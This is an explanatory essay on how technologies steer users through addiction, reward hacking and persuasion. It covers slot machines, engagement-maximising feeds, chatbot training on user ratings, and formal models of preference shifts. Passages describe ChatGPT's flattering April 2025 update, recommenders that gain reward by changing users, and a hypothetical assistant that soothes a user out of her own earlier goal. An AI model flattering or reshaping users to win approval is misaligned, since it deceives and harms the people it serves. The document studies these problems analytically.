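# How technologies can steer their users: addiction, reward hacking and influence

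## What it means for a technology to steer its user

A technology steers its user when it causes her to do, want or believe something she otherwise would not. People have suspected gambling devices and advertisements of this since at least the 1950s, and they now suspect social media feeds and chatbots such as ChatGPT too. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study how much these products actually change the people who use them.

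Suppose a woman uses three such products. One Friday evening she sits down at a slot machine with twenty dollars, and she leaves at two in the morning having lost three hundred. Her video feed used to show a mixture of cooking, football and politics. After a year it shows mostly angry political clips, she clicks on nearly all of them, and the company that runs the feed earns more from her than before. One afternoon she asks a chatbot about nuclear power, which she has opposed all her life, and after half an hour of conversation she supports it.

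The slot machine is a case of *addiction*: repeated rewards produce a pattern of use that a person keeps up in spite of the harm and in spite of wanting to cut down. The feed is a possible case of *reward hacking*, a term from AI research for a system that scores well on some measure by means that defeat the measure's purpose. The company counts clicks because clicks ought to show that people are getting what they want. If the clicks rose because her tastes narrowed, the count went up without the feed serving her any better. The chatbot is a case of *influence*, and in particular of persuasion, which changes beliefs, attitudes or actions through messages. (Some influence is also manipulation, meaning roughly that it works covertly or through a person's weaknesses, though scholars dispute the exact definition.)

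In practice, the routes overlap. A chatbot whose training rewards users' approval may learn to flatter them, which is reward hacking. A flattered user may return every night out of habit, and may believe more of what she reads. But each route can also occur alone. A slot machine can keep a player gambling with fixed odds and no record of who she is, and a single conversation can change someone's mind without creating a habit.

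### How a product adapts to its users

A *user's state* is whatever in her affects how she judges an option: her preferences, beliefs, moods and habits. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which simple changes to on-screen content affected each of these.

Nobody can observe a user's state directly, and preferences are especially hard to measure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) distinguishes stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Companies that run feeds mostly use revealed preferences, because stated ones, such as ratings, predict behaviour less well. Both kinds can mislead, since people misreport what they want and also choose things they wish they did not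 want. Preferences lead to choices, but Franklin and colleagues stress that choices often come first and give rise to the preferences.

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders what each user sees. It usually aims to maximise *engagement*, meaning use as measured by clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of what its makers or users care about, and maximising it may not give them what they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of the social network X, whose "For You" feed treated users' outrage as a sign of interest and showed them more posts that provoked it.

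Some of these systems improve by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when a higher reward follows them. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), a statement to the US Senate by a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces the method back to a draughts program from 1956 that learned to beat its creator. In draughts the reward is winning, while in a feed the action is a choice of posts and the reward may be a click. A system's *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps of reward it takes into account. If the horizon is one step, only the next click matters, but if it is longer, a post that gets no click today can still be worth showing because it makes clicks more likely next month. Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards longer horizons.

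Chatbots become fluent by learning to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and people then teach them how to respond. In Russell's account of ChatGPT, paid participants first wrote example conversations for it to imitate, and thousands of people then ranked its possible answers by criteria such as accuracy and politeness. Engineers use rankings like these to build a *reward model*, which predicts the responses people will favour. Its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Users can also supply ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update whose training used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers.

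Before releasing such an update, a company will often run an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its April 2025 update did well on these measures, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. Users in the test liked the new version, but the test recorded too little about what else the model was doing.

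### Why steering needs a comparison

The definition of steering depends on the words "otherwise would not have", which refer to something nobody can observe, such as the year the woman would have had without her feed. Her tastes might have narrowed anyway, perhaps because of an election or new friends. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, point out that once people have used an adaptive system for some time, its results cannot show whether it serves them very well or has changed them until they are easy to serve, since clicks are high in both cases.

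Hours of use are also a poor guide to whether a technology steers its user. Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner remarked in *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4* that the same pattern of reward affects people who invent, do research or compose music, whom observers call dedicated rather than compulsive. Also, if lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

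An investigator also has to decide what "otherwise" means. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the woman's tastes with those she would have developed under a recommender that picked items at random, which they use as an approximation to having no recommender. The difference is a *preference shift* that the system caused. Comparing her tastes with those she had a year ago would be cruder, because people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to software. A preference shift need not be bad, and measuring its size doesn't show whether it is. As Russell said in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences too, and nobody wants to remain a newborn baby forever.

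With real people, the standard method is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to use the product or do something else, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. The second group then shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the product. Suppose 2,000 people rate their support for nuclear power from 0 to 100, and both halves average 48. One half then discusses nuclear power with a chatbot, and the other discusses cooking with it. A week later the first group averages 54 and the second averages 50, perhaps because something in the news moved everyone by two points. The effect of discussing nuclear power is the 4-point difference between the groups, not the first group's 6-point rise.

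Since studies use different scales, researchers often divide such a difference by the *standard deviation* (SD), the typical spread of answers within a group. If that spread is 20 points, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group then scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. An effect this small can't be detected by watching one person. How easily chance alone could produce a 4-point gap depends on the size of the groups. With 1,000 people in each, it almost never would, but with 100 in each, it would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

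### Pigeons, popcorn and persuasive computers

Much of the modern worry goes back to Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957), which summarised his work on *reinforcement schedules*, the rules that determine which of an animal's responses earn a reward. His pigeons pecked a key for grain, and the schedule governed how fast and how long they pecked. He called the schedule that gives rewards after a varying number of responses "the heart of all gambling devices and systems", and wrote that animals will go on responding even at a net loss.

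The public was more alarmed by advertising. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, also from 1957, accused advertisers of "systematically feeling out our hidden weaknesses and frailties" (quoted by the Wellcome Collection). His main target was motivation research, which borrowed from psychoanalysis to look for consumers' unconscious desires. The book sold more than a million copies. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hidden Persuaders, The*, the industry replied that Packard had naively believed advertisers' own enthusiastic accounts of their success. This reply served the industry's interests, but it was probably right. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013), a review of two histories of the period, observes that all knowledge of the method must ultimately have come from people in advertising, who were selling it.

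In September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told the press that he had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds, too briefly for anyone to notice. Over six weeks, he said, popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. Magazines and senators reacted with horror. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* describes a demonstration for regulators and members of Congress in January 1958, after which one senator joked that he thought he wanted a hot dog.

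Vicary's figures were not genuine, and they would have proved little even if they had been, because he had no comparison group. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, recounts that Vicary admitted in 1962 to making the study up, and that sales of neither product rose when an independent company put the device through a controlled test. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran its own trial in 1958, flashing "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme, but telephone calls did not increase. Roughly 500 viewers wrote in to guess the message, and none guessed correctly. Almost half of them said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, which is what they would have expected from reading about Vicary. People still believed in the technique decades after he confessed. Messaris mentions a small body of academic studies with weak support for hidden messages in advertisements, but nothing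 in them resembles Vicary's original claim.

Early work on how computers could influence their users was hopeful. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) proposed a field of study for interactive technology that changes attitudes or behaviour, with examples such as video games that teach children healthy habits. BJ Fogg, a researcher at Stanford, insisted that persuasion requires intent. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them to, because nobody intended it to. Machines have no intentions either, so on this account a computer is persuasive only if a person intends it to be. That person may be the designer, someone who gives the device to somebody else, or the user herself, who may buy a calorie counter in order to eat less. Fogg's 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* also excluded coercion and deception by definition. The phrase later took on negative associations.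 In December 2021, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms: Addressing the Harms of Persuasive Technology*.

### Russell's claim about click-maximising algorithms

Fogg's definition leaves out the woman's feed, because her tastes could have narrowed without anyone at the social media company planning it. An introduction to the new field in Communications of the ACM explicitly distinguished a technology's planned effects from its side effects and covered only the planned ones. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that many recommenders rest on the mathematical assumption that a user's preferences never change, so any influence they have on those preferences is unintended. Fogg's terms would put such influence in the same category as the weather, which affects what people do without anyone intending it. But unlike the weather, a recommender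 is run by a company that benefits from what users do and rewards the system for getting them to do it.

Stuart Russell made this worry famous in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Algorithms that select content for social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell wrote that the real solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to find items she likes, because a more predictable user can be shown items that she is likely to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. An algorithm can change preferences without having political aims or a plan. If certain sequences of posts make people more likely to click on later ones, training makes those sequences more common.

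Russell has since been more careful about the evidence. In the World Economic Forum interview, he attributed the conclusion to "the mathematical models that we've built" and said that the real answer is unknown because the companies keep their data to themselves. In his Senate testimony a year later, he based the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and cited only "common sense" for the idea that people with extreme views click more predictably. Carroll, Russell and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

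The best early objection to Russell's argument is about the size of the effect. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what he describes. But it argues that making a person more predictable is hard, and that for the algorithms of the day, any gain from doing so would be negligible compared with the gain from matching content to people's existing tastes. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling her about something new. A user who discovers a video channel and then watches all of it has become more predictable, but her underlying tastes may not have changed.

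To be testable, the claim can be stated as the hypothesis that a system whose training rewards clicks will shift its users' preferences towards ones that make their clicks easier to predict, compared with how those preferences would have developed without it, and that it will do so because such shifts earn more clicks. Experiments that assign people to different feeds can test whether preferences shift in this way, but it is harder to establish why. Ashton and Franklin describe how a recommender can narrow people's tastes without any such incentive, by showing everyone what is already popular until they grow used to it, and Russell himself blames part of the damage on people who produce clickbait and disinformation. Either of these could make a feed's users more extreme and more predictable even if Russell's explanation is wrong.

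## Addiction: how repeated rewards produce use that people want to cut

Slot machines, feeds and chatbots all give rewards that people come back for, though a slot machine need not adapt to its player as a feed or a chatbot can. Much of what researchers know about the pull of such rewards comes from studies of gambling, drug use and laboratory animals.

### How a slot machine pays

Skinner's schedules differ in what an animal must do for its food. On a *ratio schedule*, it has to respond a certain number of times. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available after a certain time, and the next response collects it. A pigeon that gets grain with every fiftieth peck tends to pause after eating, because the next forty-nine pecks are certain to bring nothing. If the number varies around an average of fifty, any peck may bring grain, and the pigeon keeps up a fast, steady rate. It is also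 slow to stop pecking when the grain stops altogether, because it has gone long stretches without grain before. A slot machine pays on this variable-ratio schedule. Checking a phone for messages is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because messages arrive at unpredictable times no matter how often someone looks.

Unpredictability alone doesn't explain why slot machines are addictive, since lotteries are unpredictable too and much less addictive. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media*, the philosopher Lorenzo Manuali (2025) attributes part of the difference to speed. A lottery player waits hours or days for a result, while a slot player gets one almost at once and can play again. Slot machines that take bets on many lines at once pay out more often, and one such design gave players a better than even chance of winning on at least one line per spin. Many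 of these wins are net losses. A player who bets 50 credits and gets 25 back has lost 25, but the lights flash as they do for a win, and players later overestimate how often they won. Manuali has less evidence for the effect of speed on its own, and relies partly on the popularity of *Smash Hit*, a video game about breaking glass.

Manuali takes many of these details from *Addiction by Design* (2012), for which the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll talked to compulsive players and industry executives in Las Vegas. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* describes one of the players, a hotel worker called Mollie, who gambled away her pay in two-day binges of video poker and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. Mollie told Schüll that she was "not playing to win". She wanted to stay in what players call the zone, "where nothing else matters". Another player found winning irritating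 because she had to wait while the machine counted up the jackpot.

Compulsive gamblers are 1 to 2% of Americans, but according to studies that Schüll cites, they can generate 30 to 60% of the revenue from machine gambling. Schüll found designers talking about how to increase profits, not how to addict people. In Fogg's terms, the addiction would then be an extremely profitable side effect.

### Learning from surprise

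Theories of learning describe the effect of a reward in terms of *prediction error*, the gap between what a learner expected and what she got. In the most widely used version, temporal-difference learning, the gap at each moment is:

prediction error = reward received + γ × value expected from now on − value expected a moment ago

"Value" here means the total future reward the learner expects, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts rewards still to come. A positive error raises the earlier estimate and a negative one lowers it.

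Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first the monkey doesn't expect juice after the light, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions the monkey expects 1 whenever the light is on, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The light itself is still unexpected, and if γ is 0.9, it now produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is −1. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in 1997 in macaque brain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The cells fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a visual signal predicted the juice, they fired in response to the signal instead, and they fired less than usual when the expected juice did not arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026)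 calls the link between dopamine and prediction error one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, although some researchers dispute it.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) looked for similar learning in more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post as a lever press and each "like" as food. In their model, a user weighs the effort of posting again soon against the likes she misses by waiting. The more likes she has been getting, the more she misses by waiting, so she posts sooner. The prediction error after each post adjusts how long she waits before the next. For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Gaps between posts on Instagram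 were about 18% (eight hours) shorter when likes had been plentiful, and gaps on the forums were 8% to 18% shorter.

Records like these can't rule out that something else, such as a holiday, led people both to post more and to get more likes. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post earned 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and people waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. Likes evidently affect how often people post. But most people who worry about their phones worry about scrolling, not posting, and rewards also speed people up in activities that nobody regrets. Lindström and colleagues accept that their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive.

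Prediction errors also help explain why random rewards keep their appeal with repetition. Suppose a slot machine charges 1 credit a spin and pays 9 credits on one spin in ten, so that the player loses an average of 0.1 credits per spin. Even after she has learned this average, each win beats her expectation by 8.1 credits and each loss falls short by 0.9. A machine that returned 0.9 credits on every spin would cost her the same on average, but it would soon stop producing prediction errors, and people presumably wouldn't play it.

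However, the errors from the random machine average out to zero. A player who only learned from them would conclude that the machine loses money and stop playing. Learning may not explain the appeal of fast machines either. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, so the total they learned in a given time did not depend on the number of rewards. If people learn in the same way, players learn no more per hour from a fast machine than from a slow one, and its speed must keep them playing in some other way.

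### Habit, and wanting without liking

The player may keep playing out of habit, which in psychology means an automatic response to a cue. Habits show up mostly when a person's attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that the apple he had just eaten was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking one. Guthrie had lit it without thinking because he always smoked after eating. People sometimes open an app in much the same way, without deciding to.

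Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, retell Guthrie's story and argue that habit cannot account for addiction. People with addictions have to find money, locate a supplier and negotiate a purchase, often in difficult circumstances, and an automatic routine could not solve these new problems. The objection also applies to gambling, since cashing in a life insurance policy to keep betting takes deliberate action.

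Their own theory, first published in 1993, separates *wanting*, the drive to seek an experience, from *liking*, the pleasure it gives. In some vulnerable people, repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system, so that it reacts more and more strongly to anything they associate with the drug. This increases their wanting, which can stay high for years after they quit, while their liking stays the same or declines. The theory thus explains why people can relapse long after withdrawal symptoms have gone, even when they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much.

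The distinction between wanting and liking came out of experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains never ate voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease are less prone than other people to addictive behaviour, but up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating.

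Robinson and Berridge also offer an explanation for why losing players keep playing. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time, even though the uncertain cue brings them less food. Uncertainty can therefore increase wanting even when it lowers the expected reward. This fits well with a player who badly wants to continue and is annoyed by a jackpot. The theory was originally about drugs, though, and for gambling it rests largely on brain scans in which compulsive gamblers react unusually strongly to gambling cues. These scans can't show whether the strong reaction came before the compulsive gambling. Vulnerability also varies a great deal, since even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40% become addicted. Researchers have begun to test the distinction between wanting and liking on newer technologies, and one trial found that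 the two diverged in chatbot users.

### Plans that fail when the time comes

Economists ask whether people who keep using something would be better off using it less. According to Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of *rational addiction* (1988), they might not be. The theory assumes that consuming something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and that people take this into account. A smoker who hears that cigarettes will cost more next year would therefore start cutting down now, so that she craves them less when the price goes up. Such people can be addicted in the sense that past use increases present use, but they are following their own plans and have no reason to want anyone to stop them.

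Many addicts want somebody to stop them. David Laibson's 1997 work on *present bias* suggests why. A person with present bias gives extra weight to what happens now compared with everything that happens later. Suppose an evening session on her phone gives her 10 units of pleasure but does her 12 units of harm the next day through lost sleep and poor work, and she weights everything after today by 0.7. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she values the session at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 and plans to skip it. When the evening comes, only the harm is still in the future, so she values the session at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 and goes ahead with it.

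Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If she discounted by 0.7 for each further day of delay, she would value the session at 0.7 × 10 − 0.49 × 12 = 1.12 the day before and at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 on the evening. Both values are positive, so she would plan to use her phone and then do so. Present bias makes her break her plans because it gives all later days the same weight, which is lower than the weight of the present.

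If she knows this about herself, she may pay for a *commitment device*, which restricts her future choices, such as an app that locks her out. Otherwise, she will keep underestimating how much she will use her phone. Habit formation strengthens the temptation. If tonight's session raises the pleasure of tomorrow's from 10 to 11, the balance in favour of giving in tomorrow rises from 1.6 to 2.6, although she still plans not to.

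### Paying people to put down their phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems, and they designed an experiment to measure each. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Everyone installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned people to two treatments independently, so a participant could receive one, both or neither.

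To test for habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a cut of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made people want them less, or at least made it easier to stay away.

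Participants learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began, which let the researchers test Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Under that theory, people who plan ahead would start cutting down at once to make the later reduction easier. The participants understood the habit well enough to predict accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. But their advance reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully act on that knowledge.

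To test self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and were still using them in the final weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. The comparison group repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about six minutes a day.

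From these results the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This figure depends more on theory than the others do, because the limits reduced use by only 22 minutes and the rest comes from a model in which every lapse strengthens the habit and leads to more use later. The model has to assume, for example, how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true figure would be higher.

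The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and they took part before short videos became so popular, so the results may understate the problem for teenagers on today's video feeds. The results may also overstate how much an ordinary time-limit setting helps, because the surveys walked participants through setting their limits, and few people set limits on their own phones.

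Cutting down did not make people much happier. Those who received payments improved by 0.09 SD on a combined measure of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. Giving up a platform altogether also had small effects. In a trial that Allcott and others published in 2020, four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD. In a larger set of results from 2025, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar measure by about 0.05 SD, which would put the average person ahead of about 52% of the comparison group. All of these trials lasted weeks, so they can't show the effects of years of heavier or lighter use.

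### Whether to call it addiction

Psychiatrists use the word "addiction" more narrowly. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists nine signs of gambling disorder and requires at least four within a year for a diagnosis. The signs include needing to bet increasing sums, chasing losses, lying about gambling and repeatedly failing to stop. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continuing to play, or playing more, despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least a year. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study and does not recognise social media addiction.

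Many people who call themselves addicted would fall well short of such criteria. One student interviewed for *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* said she was addicted because she constantly worried about keeping her phone charged. Questionnaires can define addiction almost as loosely. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always experienced at least one sign of what the researchers called moderate addiction, but these signs included checking the phone immediately after waking, which over 70% of people did. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. Many heavy users may reach for the phone at certain moments out of habit, which is closer to Guthrie's cigarette than to Mollie's binges.

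The choice of word has practical consequences. A person who checks her phone because it buzzes may be able to stop by silencing it, whereas the cravings that Robinson and Berridge describe can return after months of abstinence. But no sharp line separates the two. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* treats the diagnosable disorders as the severe end of a spectrum, and notes that people can have gambling problems for a long time, or get over them, without developing a disorder.

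Allcott and colleagues reply that overuse can harm people who have no diagnosis. Habit formation and self-control problems can be measured in anyone, and a person who pays for an app to lock her out of Instagram is losing something she values. They put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across all American users. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain from it overall. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

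This reply justifies taking overuse seriously, but it uses the word "addiction" very broadly. By the economists' definition, someone who spends ten minutes a day more on Instagram than she intended has a mild case of what Mollie had. The experiment is good evidence that many people have a self-control problem of some size, but it did not measure how many have a disorder.

Courts now have to decide which designs to blame, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A merely entertaining feature makes people want to allow themselves more time for it in future. Both kinds raise engagement, so a company that measures only engagement cannot tell which it has built.

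## Why a system that maximises a response can gain by changing the user

Russell's argument that an algorithm can gain by changing its users was about feeds and clicks, but it applies to any system whose rewards come from people its actions affect. Researchers have put the argument into mathematical models, which make its assumptions easier to see.

### From fixed preferences to changing ones

Engineers usually describe reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes a state and takes an action, which earns a reward and affects what state comes next. The aim of training is to find a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total reward on average. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) applies this to feeds in the standard way, where the state is a summary of the items a user has interacted with.

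A summary of past clicks leaves out the reasons for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. The first student is therefore more likely to click on an article about national politics. The system cannot observe how interested each student is in politics, but its recommendations may change that interest.

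In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the user's state to the decision process. The system's actions can change that state, and each state has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth 100 to a person at one time and −100 at another. The total reward is therefore undefined until someone decides which version of the person scores each step.

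In their example, Alice, who has health problems, asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her some fast food. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied with her diet and the assistant, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

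Recommenders that use reinforcement learning settle the matter by default. A click comes from the user as she is when she sees the post, so these systems maximise what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*:

total = first action as judged by the user at step 1 + second action as judged by the user at step 2 + …

A policy can be said to influence a user if it makes any path her state could take more or less likely than it would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that maximises it influences her.

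This definition includes side effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower one. They compare the system's policy with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its power over the user, which they call *user tampering*. A feed that narrows tastes only because it shows everyone what is already popular influences its users, but it does not tamper with them in this sense.

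### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Suppose at each step a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If the system then stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Doing nothing earns 10, 20 and 30. A system that maximises real-time reward will therefore leave him alone if it plans one or two steps ahead, and convert him if it plans three or more. Over ten steps, converting him earns 800 and leaving him alone earns 100. The original Bob would value those ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

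These numbers are invented, but a larger fixed score for Bob's initial dislike would only delay the gain from converting him. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still raise the total score from the thirteenth step. To prevent this however far ahead the system looks, his dislike would have to grow with the number of steps it considers. But the converted Bob could inflate his scores in the same way, and Carroll and colleagues see no end to that contest. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after his conversion, which philosophers and economists dispute.

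Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case in which the user has only two possible states and can never return to the original one. If the system can get more reward per step, on average, after changing her than it ever could without changing her, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her (Theorem 1). This is because the system loses reward only once by changing her but gains at every step afterwards. If the converted Bob scored conspiracy theories at only 11, one point more than the original Bob's score for being left alone, converting him would give a higher total reward from step 112 onwards.

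The theorem does not show that a system could gain by changing real people, or how large the gains would be. It also doesn't show that such changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to get off the couch and exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad and wants more nudges. They give this example exactly the same numbers as Bob's, so no one could tell the two cases apart from the mathematics alone, although many people would approve of the trainer and not of the feed.

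### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Converting Bob increases total reward only over three or more steps, so an engineer might restrict the system to looking one step ahead. This prevents any influence that takes longer to carry out or to increase reward. But some influence increases reward immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she engages less afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead will show her clickbait because it doesn't count the later losses. With a longer horizon, it will show her real news at least until the final step, when it has no future engagement left to lose.

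So short-sightedness harms this user, although it protects Bob. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the approach worked. *Agentic AI* (2026) says that YouTube had already switched from measuring click-through rate to measuring watch time and session length around 2011–2012, and that researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects satisfaction any better. A longer horizon can also create new problems. A system that has stopped showing clickbait because it drives people away may learn to keep them by making them addicted.

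Making a system short-sighted can also be hard. In Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a learner plays a simple game in which it can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating loses it half a point immediately but gains it a whole point at the next step, much as changing a user loses engagement now and gains more later. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary learners of this kind almost always did.

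The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. In large populations cooperation often took over, even though each learner's training still counted only the immediate reward. Companies do something loosely similar when they compare versions of a recommender over several weeks and keep the one with the highest engagement. Such a test measures engagement over a longer period than the recommender itself is trained to consider.

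Krueger and colleagues also found the problem without such selection. With *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, three of five supposedly short-sighted learners kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because they had cooperated on most previous steps, they tended to receive the delayed point while cooperating again, and credited it to the current action instead of the earlier one that earned it.

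### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, a designer could change the objective instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the user judges the system's actions.

| Objective | Who judges each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at that step | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
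| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can lock in her old preferences, or make her miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Can still push her into things she comes to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the system may not alter the path of her state | Forbids good influence along with bad |
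| Myopic reward | The present user, one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

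Final reward has some appeal, because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to the objections a person had before the system changed her, so the system can do anything she will approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

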